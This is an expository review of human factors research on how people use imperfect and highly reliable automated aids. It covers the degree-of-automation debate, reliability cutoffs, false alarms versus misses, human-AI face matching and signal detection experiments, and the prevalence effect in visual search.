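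### The dispute over the degree of automation

The degree of automation is how much of the work a machine does, from gathering information to diagnosing a problem, recommending an action and carrying it out. A system that only recommends a repair has a lower degree of automation than one that makes the repair, even if the two are equally reliable.

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 16 experiments that had varied the degree of automation. More automation improved performance in routine operation, but it reduced people's awareness of the situation and worsened performance when the automation failed. Wickens called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

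Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic control simulator with one of four levels of automation (General Aviation News, 2009). When the system failed, those with more automation were worse at detecting collisions. The article calls the participants controllers, but they learned the simulator for the experiment, so the result is weak evidence about professionals.

Skraaning and Jamieson looked for the lumberjack effect among professionals and did not find it. Eight crews of three experienced operators worked in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant, where an automated aid helped them carry out a checklist. Each crew completed four scenarios, one at each of four degrees of automation. In every scenario, a valve stayed open when it should have been closed. The crews did not handle the fault measurably worse when they had more automation. Skraaning and Jamieson argued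 that the effect may not extend to experienced operators in complex settings, and that anyone who predicts it carries the burden of proof.

Wickens and others replied in 2020 that the valve had failed, not the automation, so the experiment had not tested an automation failure. They also criticized the small sample, the lack of a comparison with routine operation, and the way Skraaning and Jamieson measured situation awareness, and they objected that the two had discounted the operators' own poor ratings of the higher levels of automation.

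Mica Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness, later agreed with most of this reply. She rejected the point about the valve, because many real automation failures begin with a fault elsewhere. She argued that eight measurements per condition were too few to detect a difference. She also argued that the situation awareness questionnaire was unvalidated and came only at the end of each scenario, when the crews might already have worked out what was wrong. The operators also had no competing tasks, and a clear display may have protected them.

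Her strongest objection is that a crew that had already dealt with one stuck valve would hardly be surprised by the next. Only eight of the 32 runs could have included a crew's first fault. If Skraaning and Jamieson balanced the order of conditions, each degree of automation had two of those runs. Two runs are too few to show how operators respond to an unexpected failure, however experienced the operators are.

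Endsley's supporting evidence is not much stronger. Skraaning and Jamieson had cited three other experiments that found no significant effect, and she replied that all three showed trends towards the lumberjack effect. One had six participants and a p-value of 0.16, another had three people in each condition and a p-value of 0.07, and the third was Metzger and Parasuraman's. Small samples make all of these results uncertain, including the trends Endsley cites.

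Endsley cited a list of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation. In 58 per cent of them, the crew had lost track of the situation. The list leaves out flights on which crews recovered from the same kind of failure, so it cannot show that more automation makes a poor recovery more likely.

She argues more convincingly that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few experiments that fail to find it do not refute it. But a claim about probability must state a size, or no result could count against it. The 2014 meta-analysis is better evidence for the effect than any of the small experiments, though most of the research behind it used simpler simulations than the nuclear control room. It is still unknown whether the effect is smaller among professionals.

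These results don't settle how reliability affects professionals, because Skraaning and Jamieson varied how much the aid did, not how often it was right. Endsley says that people are more likely to let their monitoring lapse when automation is more reliable, but she bases this on other research. A simulation of air traffic flow management varied the reliability of a decision tool and found that both reliability and workload were important to performance. However, people naturally perform better with a better tool, so this finding doesn't show how carefully they checked it.

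To separate the two influences, an experiment would have to vary reliability and the degree of automation independently and expose each professional to only one failure. It would need about 120 controllers to detect even a fall in the catch rate from 75 to 50 per cent, whereas Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment had 20.

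## Pooled results on how reliable an aid must be to help

A person who misses some of a machine's failures may still do better with the machine than without it. Designers therefore want to know how often an aid can be wrong before people would do better on their own. The usual answer, about 30 per cent of the time, comes from a 2007 review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who pooled experiments on diagnostic aids, such as alarms, that indicate whether something is wrong.

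### Where the 70 per cent cutoff comes from

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how Wickens and Dixon reached their figure. They selected 16 studies in which people had an imperfect aid, could see all the raw data, and knew that the aid made mistakes. Each study also had to include a condition without an aid, because the question was whether an imperfect aid is better than none. An aid can help people by this measure even if it would do better still with nobody supervising it.

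The studies supplied 35 comparisons. Most concerned the task the aid supported, and some concerned other tasks people did at the same time. Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not significant. They gave a few comparisons a 2 or −2, when people did significantly better or worse at one level of reliability than at another that already differed from no aid. They fitted a straight line to the scores, and the line rose with reliability and crossed zero at 70 per cent.

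Some accounts give the cutoff a standard error of 14 percentage points, which would mean a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 43 to 97 per cent. Rein and colleagues report a much narrower interval, from 63 to 77 per cent. That interval is 14 points wide, so its width and the reported standard error may be the same figure.

The scoring has a weakness, because statistical significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the difference. In one study of aircraft conflict detection, an aid improved performance by about one standard deviation, but the result was not significant and would score 0. In a simpler detection task, an improvement less than half as large was significant and would score 1. Some of the studies, including the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, also had no unaided condition similar enough to the aided one for a fair comparison.

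### A second estimate

Rein and colleagues left out those studies, added newer ones, and repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Instead of scoring significance, they calculated Cohen's d, the difference between average performance with and without the aid, divided by the standard deviation. (It is unrelated to d′.) Their fitted line was

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which crosses zero at 65 per cent. According to this line, a 75 per cent reliable aid improves performance by about 0.7 standard deviations, and a 60 per cent reliable one worsens it by about 0.4.

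The new cutoff is close to the old one, but its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from 39 to 72 per cent. The interval should probably be even wider, because Rein and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly resampling the 34 comparisons as if they were independent, although many were different measurements from the same experiment. Reliability also accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped.

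There is also very little evidence that aids do harm. All nine comparisons in which people did worse with an aid came from two studies that used similar tasks and were run by the same research group. Without those two studies, there would be no crossing point to estimate.

Six of the 12 studies tested aids at two levels of reliability. The table shows the average effect at each level, in standard deviations, calculated from the figures that Rein and colleagues list.

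| Task | Less reliable aid | More reliable aid |
|---|---|---|
| Flying a simulated drone | −0.6 (at 64%) | −0.2 (at 80%) |
| Air traffic control | 0.1 (at 67%) | 0.5 (at 75%) |
| Driving | 1.1 (at 71%) | 1.7 (at 96%) |
| Combat identification | 0.8 (at 75%) | 1.6 (at 88%) |
| Visual search | 1.4 (at 75%) | 6.1 (at 95%) |
| Detecting rare signals | 0.5 (at 95%) | 0.8 (at 98%) |

In every study, people did better with the more reliable aid, but the reliability at which an aid began to help differed between studies. A straight line through the two drone results puts this break-even point at about 87 per cent, while the driving aid clearly helped at 71 per cent. The evidence that reliability matters is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular cutoff.

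Some aids that were less than 70 per cent reliable have still helped. In a visual search experiment that Rein and colleagues include, a 67 per cent reliable aid improved performance by about three standard deviations. St. John and colleagues in 2005, and de Visser and Parasuraman in 2007, also found benefits below 70 per cent when users could see the raw data. Access to the raw data cannot fully explain these benefits, because Wickens and Dixon pooled only studies that provided it. How quickly people can check the data probably matters more. They can check a cue that points to part of a picture with a glance, but checking a warning about a hard-to-read gauge may take several seconds of mental arithmetic.

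### Poor aids and busy people

Wickens and Dixon found that performance depended more on an aid's reliability when workload was high. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), an experiment from the same group, shows how large the difference can be. In it, 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, searched the ground for camouflaged objects, and watched gauges for system failures. One group had no help with the gauges. The others had an audible alert that was either perfect or, by the experimenters' count, 60 per cent reliable. The errors were mostly false alarms in one version of the imperfect alert and mostly misses in the other.

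| | No alert | Perfect alert | Poor alert, mostly false alarms | Poor alert, mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

Even the poor alerts helped when pilots were only steering. Pilots who had them found every failure and responded in less than half the time unaided pilots took. But while inspecting a target, pilots with the poor alerts found only about half of the failures, whereas unaided pilots found nearly all. Each pilot faced only ten failures, so these figures are rough, but the reversal is too large to dismiss.

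A pilot with time to spare can check the gauges rather than rely on an alert, but a busy pilot has to decide whether the alert is worth an interruption. The busy pilot may also stop checking the gauges when there is no alert. A poor aid therefore does the most harm when people are busy, which is also when they most want automation.

### Why people keep using a poor aid

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) put the break-even point at about 75 per cent reliability and note that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it. The 1993 experiment by May and colleagues showed that low reliability does not guarantee careful monitoring.

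One reason is that people who ignore the aid must do all of its work themselves. In experiments from Schuler's University of Michigan dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), people looked for threats in images with an imperfect aid while using a joystick to keep a moving target on track. They accepted lower accuracy on the images in exchange for more time on the tracking task. They depended on the aid too much if judged on the images alone, but their choice may have been sensible given both tasks. Moray raised the same objection to the diagnosis of complacency.

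People may also not know that the aid is making them worse. To find out, they would need to know how often the aid is right and how often they would be right without it. People who always have the aid get little evidence about their unaided accuracy, and every aid error they miss makes the aid seem more reliable than it is.

But an unreliable aid can hurt performance even when people know about its errors. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students did a joystick task while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Half of the 80 trials contained a system failure. One group had an aid that announced every failure but also gave a false alarm on 32 of the 40 trials without one. The experimenters told this group what kind of mistake to expect, and after every trial the screen showed whether the participant had been right. The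 group still agreed with 35 per cent of the false alarms. Their sensitivity (d′) was 2.0, compared with 3.0 for people with no aid.

The aid in that experiment sounded on nine trials out of ten, so hearing it gave participants almost no information. They could have recovered most of their unaided performance by ignoring it, but they didn't. This suggests that an alarm affects how people interpret ambiguous evidence, or leaves them less time to interpret it, even when they know the alarm is often wrong.

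### What a single percentage leaves out

Reliability combines an aid's performance on faulty cases with its performance on sound ones. When faults are rare, the sound cases dominate. The alarm in the earlier example, which sounded in 99 per cent of dangerous cases and 1 per cent of safe ones, has what medical writers call 99 per cent sensitivity (its hit rate, not d′) and 99 per cent specificity. If one case in 100 is faulty, rather than one in 1,000 as before, it produces these results over 10,000 cases:

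| | Faulty case | Sound case |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 99 | 99 |
| Alarm stays silent | 1 | 9,801 |

The alarm is right in 99 per cent of cases, but half of the times it sounds, nothing is wrong. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, is 50 per cent:

positive predictive value = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms).

The alarm's negative predictive value, the share of cases with no alarm that have no fault, is 99.99 per cent. If half of all cases were faulty instead of one in 100, the alarm's reliability would be the same, but its positive predictive value would be 99 per cent.

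If 100 of 10,000 cases are faulty, an alarm that never sounds is 99 per cent reliable, since it is wrong only on those 100. Similarly, in the pooled data, the 95 per cent reliable aid for detecting rare signals flagged only 40 per cent of them, and an aid that never responded would have been right about as often. The 95 per cent reliable aid helped people less than the 75 per cent reliable aid for visual search, which flagged three-quarters of its targets.

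How often problems occur matters when applying the cutoff outside the laboratory. In several of these experiments, about half of all cases were faulty, but dangerous events are usually much rarer in practice. Wickens and Colcombe note that in some systems for detecting air traffic conflicts, well over half of the alarms may be false.

The percentage also depends on what an analyst counts as a case. The FAA wanted a cutoff to judge Conflict Probe, software that warns controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft come too close. Engineers had tested it on about 17,000 simulated encounters, counting any two aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other, although a real conflict required them to be within 5 miles and 1,000 feet. When Rein and colleagues counted all the harmless encounters the software had correctly left alone as successes, its reliability was above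 their confidence interval for the cutoff, but when they counted none of them, it was below the interval.

The drone experiment has the same problem. The "60 per cent reliable" alert that tended towards false alarms made three false alarms and one miss, and the experimenters counted those four errors against ten system failures. They did not count the rest of the flight, when it correctly stayed silent. The aid in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues was also "60 per cent reliable", but it made 32 errors in 80 separate trials.

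A reliability percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing how well someone could do by guessing. An aid that is right half the time is worthless for a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally common. In the space-capsule simulation that Manzey and colleagues used, a fault could be any of nine kinds, so an aid that named the right one half the time would do far better than chance and could save an operator a lot of searching.

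Positive predictive value would not make a better universal cutoff. Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable relationship between the benefit of an aid and either its positive predictive value or its hit rate. A higher false-alarm rate appeared to go with a smaller benefit, but the trend reversed when they removed four extreme results. These results show that positive predictive value cannot predict the benefit of an aid on its own, but the studies were too few and their tasks too different to show that it is unimportant.

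### False alarms, misses and what people do about them

Two aids with the same reliability can change people's behaviour in different ways. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes between compliance, which is acting when an aid signals a problem, and reliance, which is taking no action or precautions when it doesn't. False alarms should reduce compliance because they give people a reason to doubt the alarm, while misses should reduce reliance because they give people a reason to doubt that the absence of an alarm means there is no problem. A rational user's compliance depends on the aid's positive predictive value, which is the probability that there is a problem when it signals one. Their reliance depends on its negative predictive value, which is the probability that there is no problem when it signals none.

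Eye movements in the drone experiment largely fit this account. During quiet periods, pilots with the alert that mostly missed failures spent 18.6 per cent of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 13.0 per cent for pilots with no alert, so the alert added to the work it was supposed to save. But when it sounded during a busy period, they looked at the gauges within about 4 seconds, as quickly as pilots with the perfect alert. Pilots with the alert that mostly gave false alarms took 16 seconds to look, and Wickens and colleagues estimated that they then spent another 7.5 seconds making sure that the problem was real.

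False alarms weaken reliance as well. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so participants didn't need to watch the gauge while the aid was silent. They still did worse on the joystick task during silent periods than people with a perfect aid, which suggests they were watching the gauge anyway. Misses did not similarly weaken compliance.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found the same asymmetry with aids that made both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red cue that meant "threat" or a green one that meant "no threat". When a quarter of the red cues were wrong, the green cues had no measurable effect on the students' decisions, even though 90 per cent of the green cues were right. Changing the accuracy of the green cues did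 not affect how the students responded to red ones.

Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing a threat, and so stop trusting an all-clear as soon as they have any doubt about the aid. Misses were as easy to notice as false alarms in their study, because participants saw a cue on every trial and were told each time whether they had been right, so a difference in visibility doesn't explain the result.

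Schuler did not find this asymmetry. The 125 participants in one experiment adjusted their responses to alarms and to silence separately, according to the predictive value of each. Schuler also pooled earlier studies and found that people verified an aid's output more often as its predictive values fell. Missed events seemed to affect their checking more than false alarms did, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08). Whether doubt about alarms spreads to silence may depend on how easily people can check for themselves, but these experiments differ in too many ways to show whether it does.

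It is also unclear whether false alarms or misses do more harm. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, people with the false-alarm-prone aid distinguished failures from normal operation less well than people with the miss-prone one. Wickens and Colcombe found the opposite. They gave student pilots a 75 per cent reliable alert for conflicts with other aircraft. In one experiment it made ten false alarms and ten misses for every 80 aircraft, and in another, 16 false alarms and four misses. Pilots were slower to trust the second version, but judged conflicts more accurately with it and did their other task better.

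The two results are compatible if people can tolerate a moderate number of false alarms but not a large number. About 28 per cent of alarms were false in Wickens and Colcombe's second experiment, against 44 per cent in Dixon's. However, Wickens and Colcombe compared separate experiments, so something other than the balance of errors could have caused the difference.

### How good the user is without the aid

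Suppose a user follows an aid on some share w of cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right, and uses her own judgement on the rest. If the aid is right with probability r and she is right with probability h, their joint accuracy is

w × r + (1 − w) × h.

The aid improves the user's accuracy only when its reliability, r, is higher than her unaided accuracy, h. If she follows an 80 per cent reliable aid half the time, her accuracy rises from 60 to 70 per cent if she is a novice and falls from 90 to 85 per cent if she is an expert. The break-even point for this simple user is her own accuracy, so it will be 70 per cent only by coincidence.

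A better user would rely on the aid when the evidence was unclear and overrule it when she was sure, so she could benefit from an aid less accurate than herself. If she weighed its advice perfectly and without effort, any aid that carried information would help her at least a little, and there would be no cutoff. The cutoffs researchers observe therefore depend as much on how people weigh advice, and on how much attending to it distracts them from other work, as on the aid itself.

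The experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues suggests that an aid may need to be much more accurate than its user. In the two conditions with less reliable cues, the cues were right about 81 per cent of the time, well above 70. After some practice, participants reached a d′ of 1.41 without cues, equivalent to about 76 per cent correct for someone with no bias towards either answer. With the cues they reached 1.46, not a significant improvement. In the other two conditions, the cues were right about 92 per cent of the time, and d′ rose from 1.18 to 2.39. Participants could have done better still by simply following the cues.

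An aid that helps on average can still make people perform worse on the cases it gets wrong. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe a command and control experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman in which participants had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and the best friendly unit to engage it, with advice that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more when the aid was 80 per cent reliable than when it was 60 per cent reliable. Wrong information did not have this effect when the aid only listed possible pairings with facts such as distances and left the choice to the participant.

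The 80 per cent reliable aid can still lead to more correct decisions overall, because it gives wrong advice half as often. But if its errors occur in the most dangerous cases, the 60 per cent reliable aid could be safer.

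## Experiments with aids more accurate than their users

A person who always agrees with an aid is as accurate as the aid. Overriding it improves accuracy only if the person can tell the aid's errors from its correct answers. In many experiments, people can't do this well enough, and their final answers are less accurate than the aid's own.

*Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes this with the German verb *verschlimmbessern*, which means to make something worse by trying to improve it. The article draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey, *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*. Manzey also led the experiments in which engineering students followed a wrong diagnosis.

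An In-Mind article argues that researchers used to worry about people following flawed aids, but that some aids are now better than experts. In one study of lung cancer on CT scans, experienced radiologists were right about 60 per cent of the time and an AI system 80 per cent. The article therefore examines what happens when the AI is right and the human disagrees, and compares the human and AI together with each alone.

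Overriding such an aid is risky. Suppose a person who is right 76 per cent of the time checks software that is right 97.6 per cent of the time, on a question with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about a quarter of cases, and the software is right in 93 per cent of those disagreements. The person would have to be unusually good at picking out the other 7 per cent for overriding to help.

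### Matching faces with accurate software

The figures in that calculation come from one of five preregistered experiments that Carragher and Hancock (2022) report in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. Members of the public in the UK judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They judged 84 pairs unaided and another 84 with a message on screen. For most participants the message gave the software's answer, such as "Computer says: same", while a control group saw that the computer was offline. Carragher and Hancock told participants to correct the software when they thought it was wrong, and in most of the experiments also told them exactly how accurate it was.

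The last column of the table shows how accurate people would have been if they had followed the software on a random half of the pairs and their own judgement on the rest.

| Software's accuracy | Condition | People alone | People with software | Following it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Accuracy known | 75.5% | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| 97.6% | Accuracy known, similarity score shown | 76.2% | 86.6% | 86.9% |
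| 92.9% | Accuracy known | 76.6% | 84.0% | 84.8% |
| 92.9% | Accuracy unknown | 74.3% | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| 90.5% | Software wrong on easy pairs | 75.3% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 90.5% | Software wrong on hard pairs | 76.5% | 83.1% | 83.5% |
| 54.8% | Accuracy known | 73.9% | 73.6% | 64.4% |
| 54.8% | Accuracy unknown | 76.0% | 75.0% | 65.4% |

Every accurate version of the software helped people, but they remained much less accurate than the software itself. In the first experiment, their sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.67 to 2.34, while the software's was 3.96.

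That software was wrong on two of the 84 pairs. Participants made about 14 errors each, so at least 12 of those came from overriding it when it was right. They also tended to accept its mistakes. When it gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was 5 percentage points lower than before for photographs of the same person and 15 points lower for photographs of different people, though these figures come from only four pairs.

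Carragher and Hancock expected people to beat the software when it was wrong only on easy pairs, which 89 to 99 per cent of people had judged correctly without help. Participants still did worse than the software, and its wrong answers made them less accurate even on those pairs.

More encouragingly, the poor software did people no measurable harm, even when they had been told only that it would be right on "most" trials. They evidently noticed something about its quality and gave it little weight. So they weren't simply following whatever software they were given half the time, although that rule predicts their accuracy with the good software surprisingly well.

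The real system behind the simulation got all 168 pairs right, so Carragher and Hancock created the software's errors by changing its answer on selected pairs, usually those where its confidence was lowest. Participants earned £2.50, and nothing depended on their answers. Professionals might take more care, but that may not make them accurate enough. Carragher and Hancock cite a study in which passport officers were no better on average than untrained people, with individual officers ranging from 57 to 95 per cent correct.

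Half of the pairs showed different people, whereas impostors are rare at a real border. Mueller (2024) studied rare mismatches in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* and found that the software helps its users but can also bias them.

### The best possible pair

A person and an aid that make different mistakes could in principle do better together than either does alone, so beating the aid is a modest target. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) set out to find how much better by comparing people's performance with seven statistical models of how two judges might combine their opinions.

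In one experiment, 113 participants judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in squares of randomly coloured dots. Each dot had a 52 per cent chance of being the dominant colour, so the difference was small. Participants judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that gave its answer a second before the image appeared. They knew that the aid was right 93 per cent of the time, and after every image they learned whether their own answer had been correct.

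In the best model, the person averages her own evidence with the aid's and gives more weight to whichever of them is more sensitive. If their errors are independent, the pair's sensitivity is

d′(pair) = √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²).

The aid's d′ was 3.0, so a person with a d′ of 2.2 could reach about 3.7 by combining their own judgments with the aid's. The table shows how far each model's prediction was above or below participants' actual d′, pooled over three experiments.

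| What the person does | Prediction minus actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Weights both sets of evidence by sensitivity | +1.00 |
| Weights both sets of evidence equally | +0.92 |
| Demands less evidence for the aid's answer, by the best amount | +0.69 |
| Answers "orange" if either she or the aid thinks so | +0.46 |
| Always follows whichever of them is more sensitive | +0.29 |
| Follows the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
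| Follows the aid in half of disagreements | −0.27 |

The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.54, about a third of the gain they would have had under the best model. The first two models require an aid that reports the strength of its evidence. In two of the experiments the aid did this, with messages such as "Orange 2.14", but participants who saw these messages did no better than those who saw only a colour.

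A strategy of following the aid in 93 per cent of disagreements came closest to the observed sensitivity, but people probably weren't using it, because it predicts a much stronger bias towards the aid's answer than they showed. Two other explanations fitted the data about equally well. In one, each person follows the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, and that share ranges from almost none to almost all across people. In the other, everyone lowers the amount of evidence they need to agree with the aid, but by too little. Participants' response criteria moved by about 0.57, roughly half the optimal 1.19. Bartlett and McCarley thought the second explanation more plausible because it doesn't require people to use the aid in completely different ways.

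The two explanations imply different behaviour on difficult cases. If people shift their criterion, they will override the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong. If they follow a fixed share of its answers, they will override it equally often on hard and easy cases. Carragher and Hancock found that correct answers from the software improved accuracy most on the pairs people found hardest. This seems to favour the criterion account, but accuracy on hard pairs also had more room to improve.

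A more realistic task produced worse results. Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022), in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, asked people to find knives in X-ray images of luggage, again with a 93 per cent reliable aid. Performance was closest to the least efficient model tested, in which the person follows the aid in half of disagreements. Changing when the aid gave its answer, how certain people were about what to look for, or how many bags contained a knife made little difference.

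McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reported that pairs of people were substantially more efficient than a person with an aid. The difficulty of combining two judgements therefore cannot fully explain why people use aids inefficiently.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* measured efficiency in a shape-sorting task as the ratio of people's performance with an aid to their performance without one, rather than using the machine as the benchmark. Valid advice generally left that ratio unchanged, although aids still helped with difficult shapes. This ratio can show whether an aid helps people, but not how much of the aid's accuracy they fail to use.

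### Who is better alone

In-Mind cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, as evidence that the problem extends well beyond these tasks. Combinations tended to perform better than either partner alone when the human was the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

If a person follows the AI on a random share of cases, the pair's performance always falls between the person's and the AI's. The pair can do better than both only if the person takes advice selectively. The contrast therefore suggests that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to take the AI's advice. This is only an inference, because tasks in which people beat AI may differ in other ways. For instance, the person may have information that the AI lacks.

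Rieger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about highly reliable aids a year later. A meta-analysis from 2024 cannot cover the AI systems of 2026, but better AI should increase the number of tasks on which a person and an aid together do worse than the aid alone. Overriding a better aid also loses more accuracy. If a person who is right 76 per cent of the time follows an aid in half of disagreements, improving the aid from 93 to 99 per cent raises the pair's accuracy by only three points.

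### Why people override correct advice

In-Mind gives three reasons why people don't always follow an AI that is more accurate than they are. They are often legally and ethically responsible for the decision, so they feel they have to contribute something. They also underestimate the AI's accuracy, and they dismiss advice from a machine more readily than the same advice from a human.

The experiments give little support to a simple version of the second reason. In the face-matching experiments, telling people the software's exact accuracy did not change how well they used it. Bartlett and McCarley's participants also knew the aid's accuracy, and saw evidence of it after every image. In-Mind's claim is subtler, that people act as if the AI were less accurate even when they have seen the statistics. But this comes close to just describing the behaviour that needs explaining.

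People may also underuse a good aid without distrusting it because they respond sluggishly to all new information. In signal detection tasks without any aid, they adjust their criterion too little when signals become more common or when the rewards change. Researchers call this "sluggish beta", after beta, a measure of the criterion. When Bartlett and McCarley awarded five points for each correct answer and deducted five for each error, people did not use the aid reliably better, although an incentive might be expected to overcome simple laziness.

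The need to contribute remains a plausible explanation, but none of these experiments varied how responsible people felt. One could test it by telling half of the participants that the software's answer was final unless they objected, and the other half that the decision was theirs.

### Possible remedies

In-Mind supports keeping people involved. It recommends including users in the design of AI systems, having the AI report its confidence and the kinds of cases that are difficult for it, and adapting its help to each user's strengths. It also suggests "smart teaming", in which the AI decides alone when its confidence is high and the user is likely to struggle, and otherwise requests the user's judgement.

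Reporting an aid's confidence has done little to help users so far. People did not use the numbers in the dot task. In one of the face-matching experiments, the software displayed a similarity score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for "same". Its two errors had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold than any of its correct answers. Participants could have judged those two pairs themselves and accepted the rest of the software's answers, yet showing the score did not significantly improve their performance. In-Mind acknowledges that people struggle with probabilities and proposes labels such as "low", "medium" and "high". But in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley found that changing how the aid presented its advice did not affect how much people depended on it.

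Smart teaming avoids this difficulty because the person never sees most of the cases she might wrongly override. With those similarity scores, software that referred only scores between 0.44 and 0.56 would have sent her two pairs out of 84. Even if she had got both wrong, the team would have been as accurate as the software alone. However, this was easy because both of the software's errors had scores next to the threshold. Real systems also make confident mistakes, including some that would be obvious to a person, and she would never see those.

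Carragher and Hancock suggest asking the person to judge each case before she sees the software's answer, then combining the two judgements with a formula. Earlier research on faces found that such combinations can be more accurate than either the human or the software alone. The formula weighs the two judgements, which people do badly, but the person still has to do all the work on every case. Carragher and Hancock add that she would still need a way to report a glaring error by the software.

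### How disuse and complacency fit together

In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's 1993 experiment, people using automation of constant reliability missed two-thirds of its failures. In the face-matching experiments, people kept overriding software that was more accurate than they were. The same person can show both faults, even though they can look like opposites.

Suppose someone who is right 84 per cent of the time on her own (a d′ of 2.0) checks 1,000 outputs from a machine, 930 of which are right. The two possible answers are equally common, and her errors are independent of the machine's. The table shows the expected number of errors for four ways of using the machine.

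| How she uses the machine | Correct outputs she overrides | Wrong outputs she accepts | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 148 | 11 | 159 |
| Leans towards it as much as people in the dot task did | 54 | 23 | 77 |
| Leans towards it by the best amount | 10 | 43 | 53 |
| Always agrees | 0 | 70 | 70 |

The person in the second row overrides 54 correct outputs and accepts 23 of the 70 wrong ones, so she makes 77 errors, while the machine alone makes 70. A researcher studying disuse would correctly report that she did worse than the machine, and one studying complacency would correctly report that she accepted wrong outputs. She makes both kinds of error because her evidence sometimes contradicts a correct output and sometimes appears to confirm a wrong one.

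The person who uses the machine best accepts 61 per cent of its wrong outputs, far more than the person who underuses it. Researchers who counted only missed failures would therefore call the best user more complacent. But calling this person the best user assumes that all errors are equally bad. If overriding a correct output only sends the case for a second check, and accepting a wrong one does ten times as much damage, ignoring the machine becomes the best of the four options and always agreeing with it becomes the worst.

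The two kinds of experiment also differ in what limits people's performance. In the flight simulation, people who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly every failure, so those who missed failures while doing other tasks lacked attention rather than judgement. People matching faces had no other task and no time limit, but their judgement was poor. Getting people to check more would help in the simulation but could easily do harm in face matching.

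The default response matters as well. In the flight simulation, participants who did nothing accepted whatever the automation did. Carragher and Hancock's participants had to answer for every pair, so they formed their own opinion and had a chance to override the aid 84 times. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's diagnosis task falls in between. People had to respond to every diagnosis, but anyone who used the readings could get a clear answer. Participants rarely rejected good advice, but many followed the wrong diagnosis.

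Frequent errors by an aid only partly explain why people override it. Bartlett and McCarley's aid was wrong seven times in 100, often enough to keep people suspicious, but people also overrode the best face-matching software, which was wrong only twice in 84 pairs. Those 84 pairs took only minutes, though, and nobody in these experiments used an accurate aid for months, so the results don't show whether people would rely on one more after longer use.

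If attention explains the difference between the two literatures, giving people a second task should shift them from disuse toward complacency. In Schuler's experiments, people with a tracking task depended too much on an imperfect aid for their other task, which gives this prediction some support. A stronger test would give the same people the same accurate aid with and without the tracking task, and count how often they override correct outputs and accept wrong ones.

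## Visual search experiments on rare targets

Someone who checks a machine that is right 99 times in 100 is searching for rare errors. People miss rare things even when no machine is helping them, and psychologists have studied this separately from automation, mostly by having people search pictures for a target. As prevalence (the share of pictures that contain a target) falls, people miss a larger share of the targets, which is called the prevalence effect. If this effect is strong enough, it could explain why people miss the errors of reliable machines, even if trust and complacency play no part.

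Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, demonstrated the effect with a task resembling baggage screening. People looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. They were also much quicker to decide that a picture had no tool when tools were rare.

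People still missed fewer tools in total at the lower prevalence, because fewer tools appeared. In 1,000 pictures, a 7 per cent miss rate at the higher prevalence means 35 missed tools, while a 30 per cent miss rate at the lower one means three.

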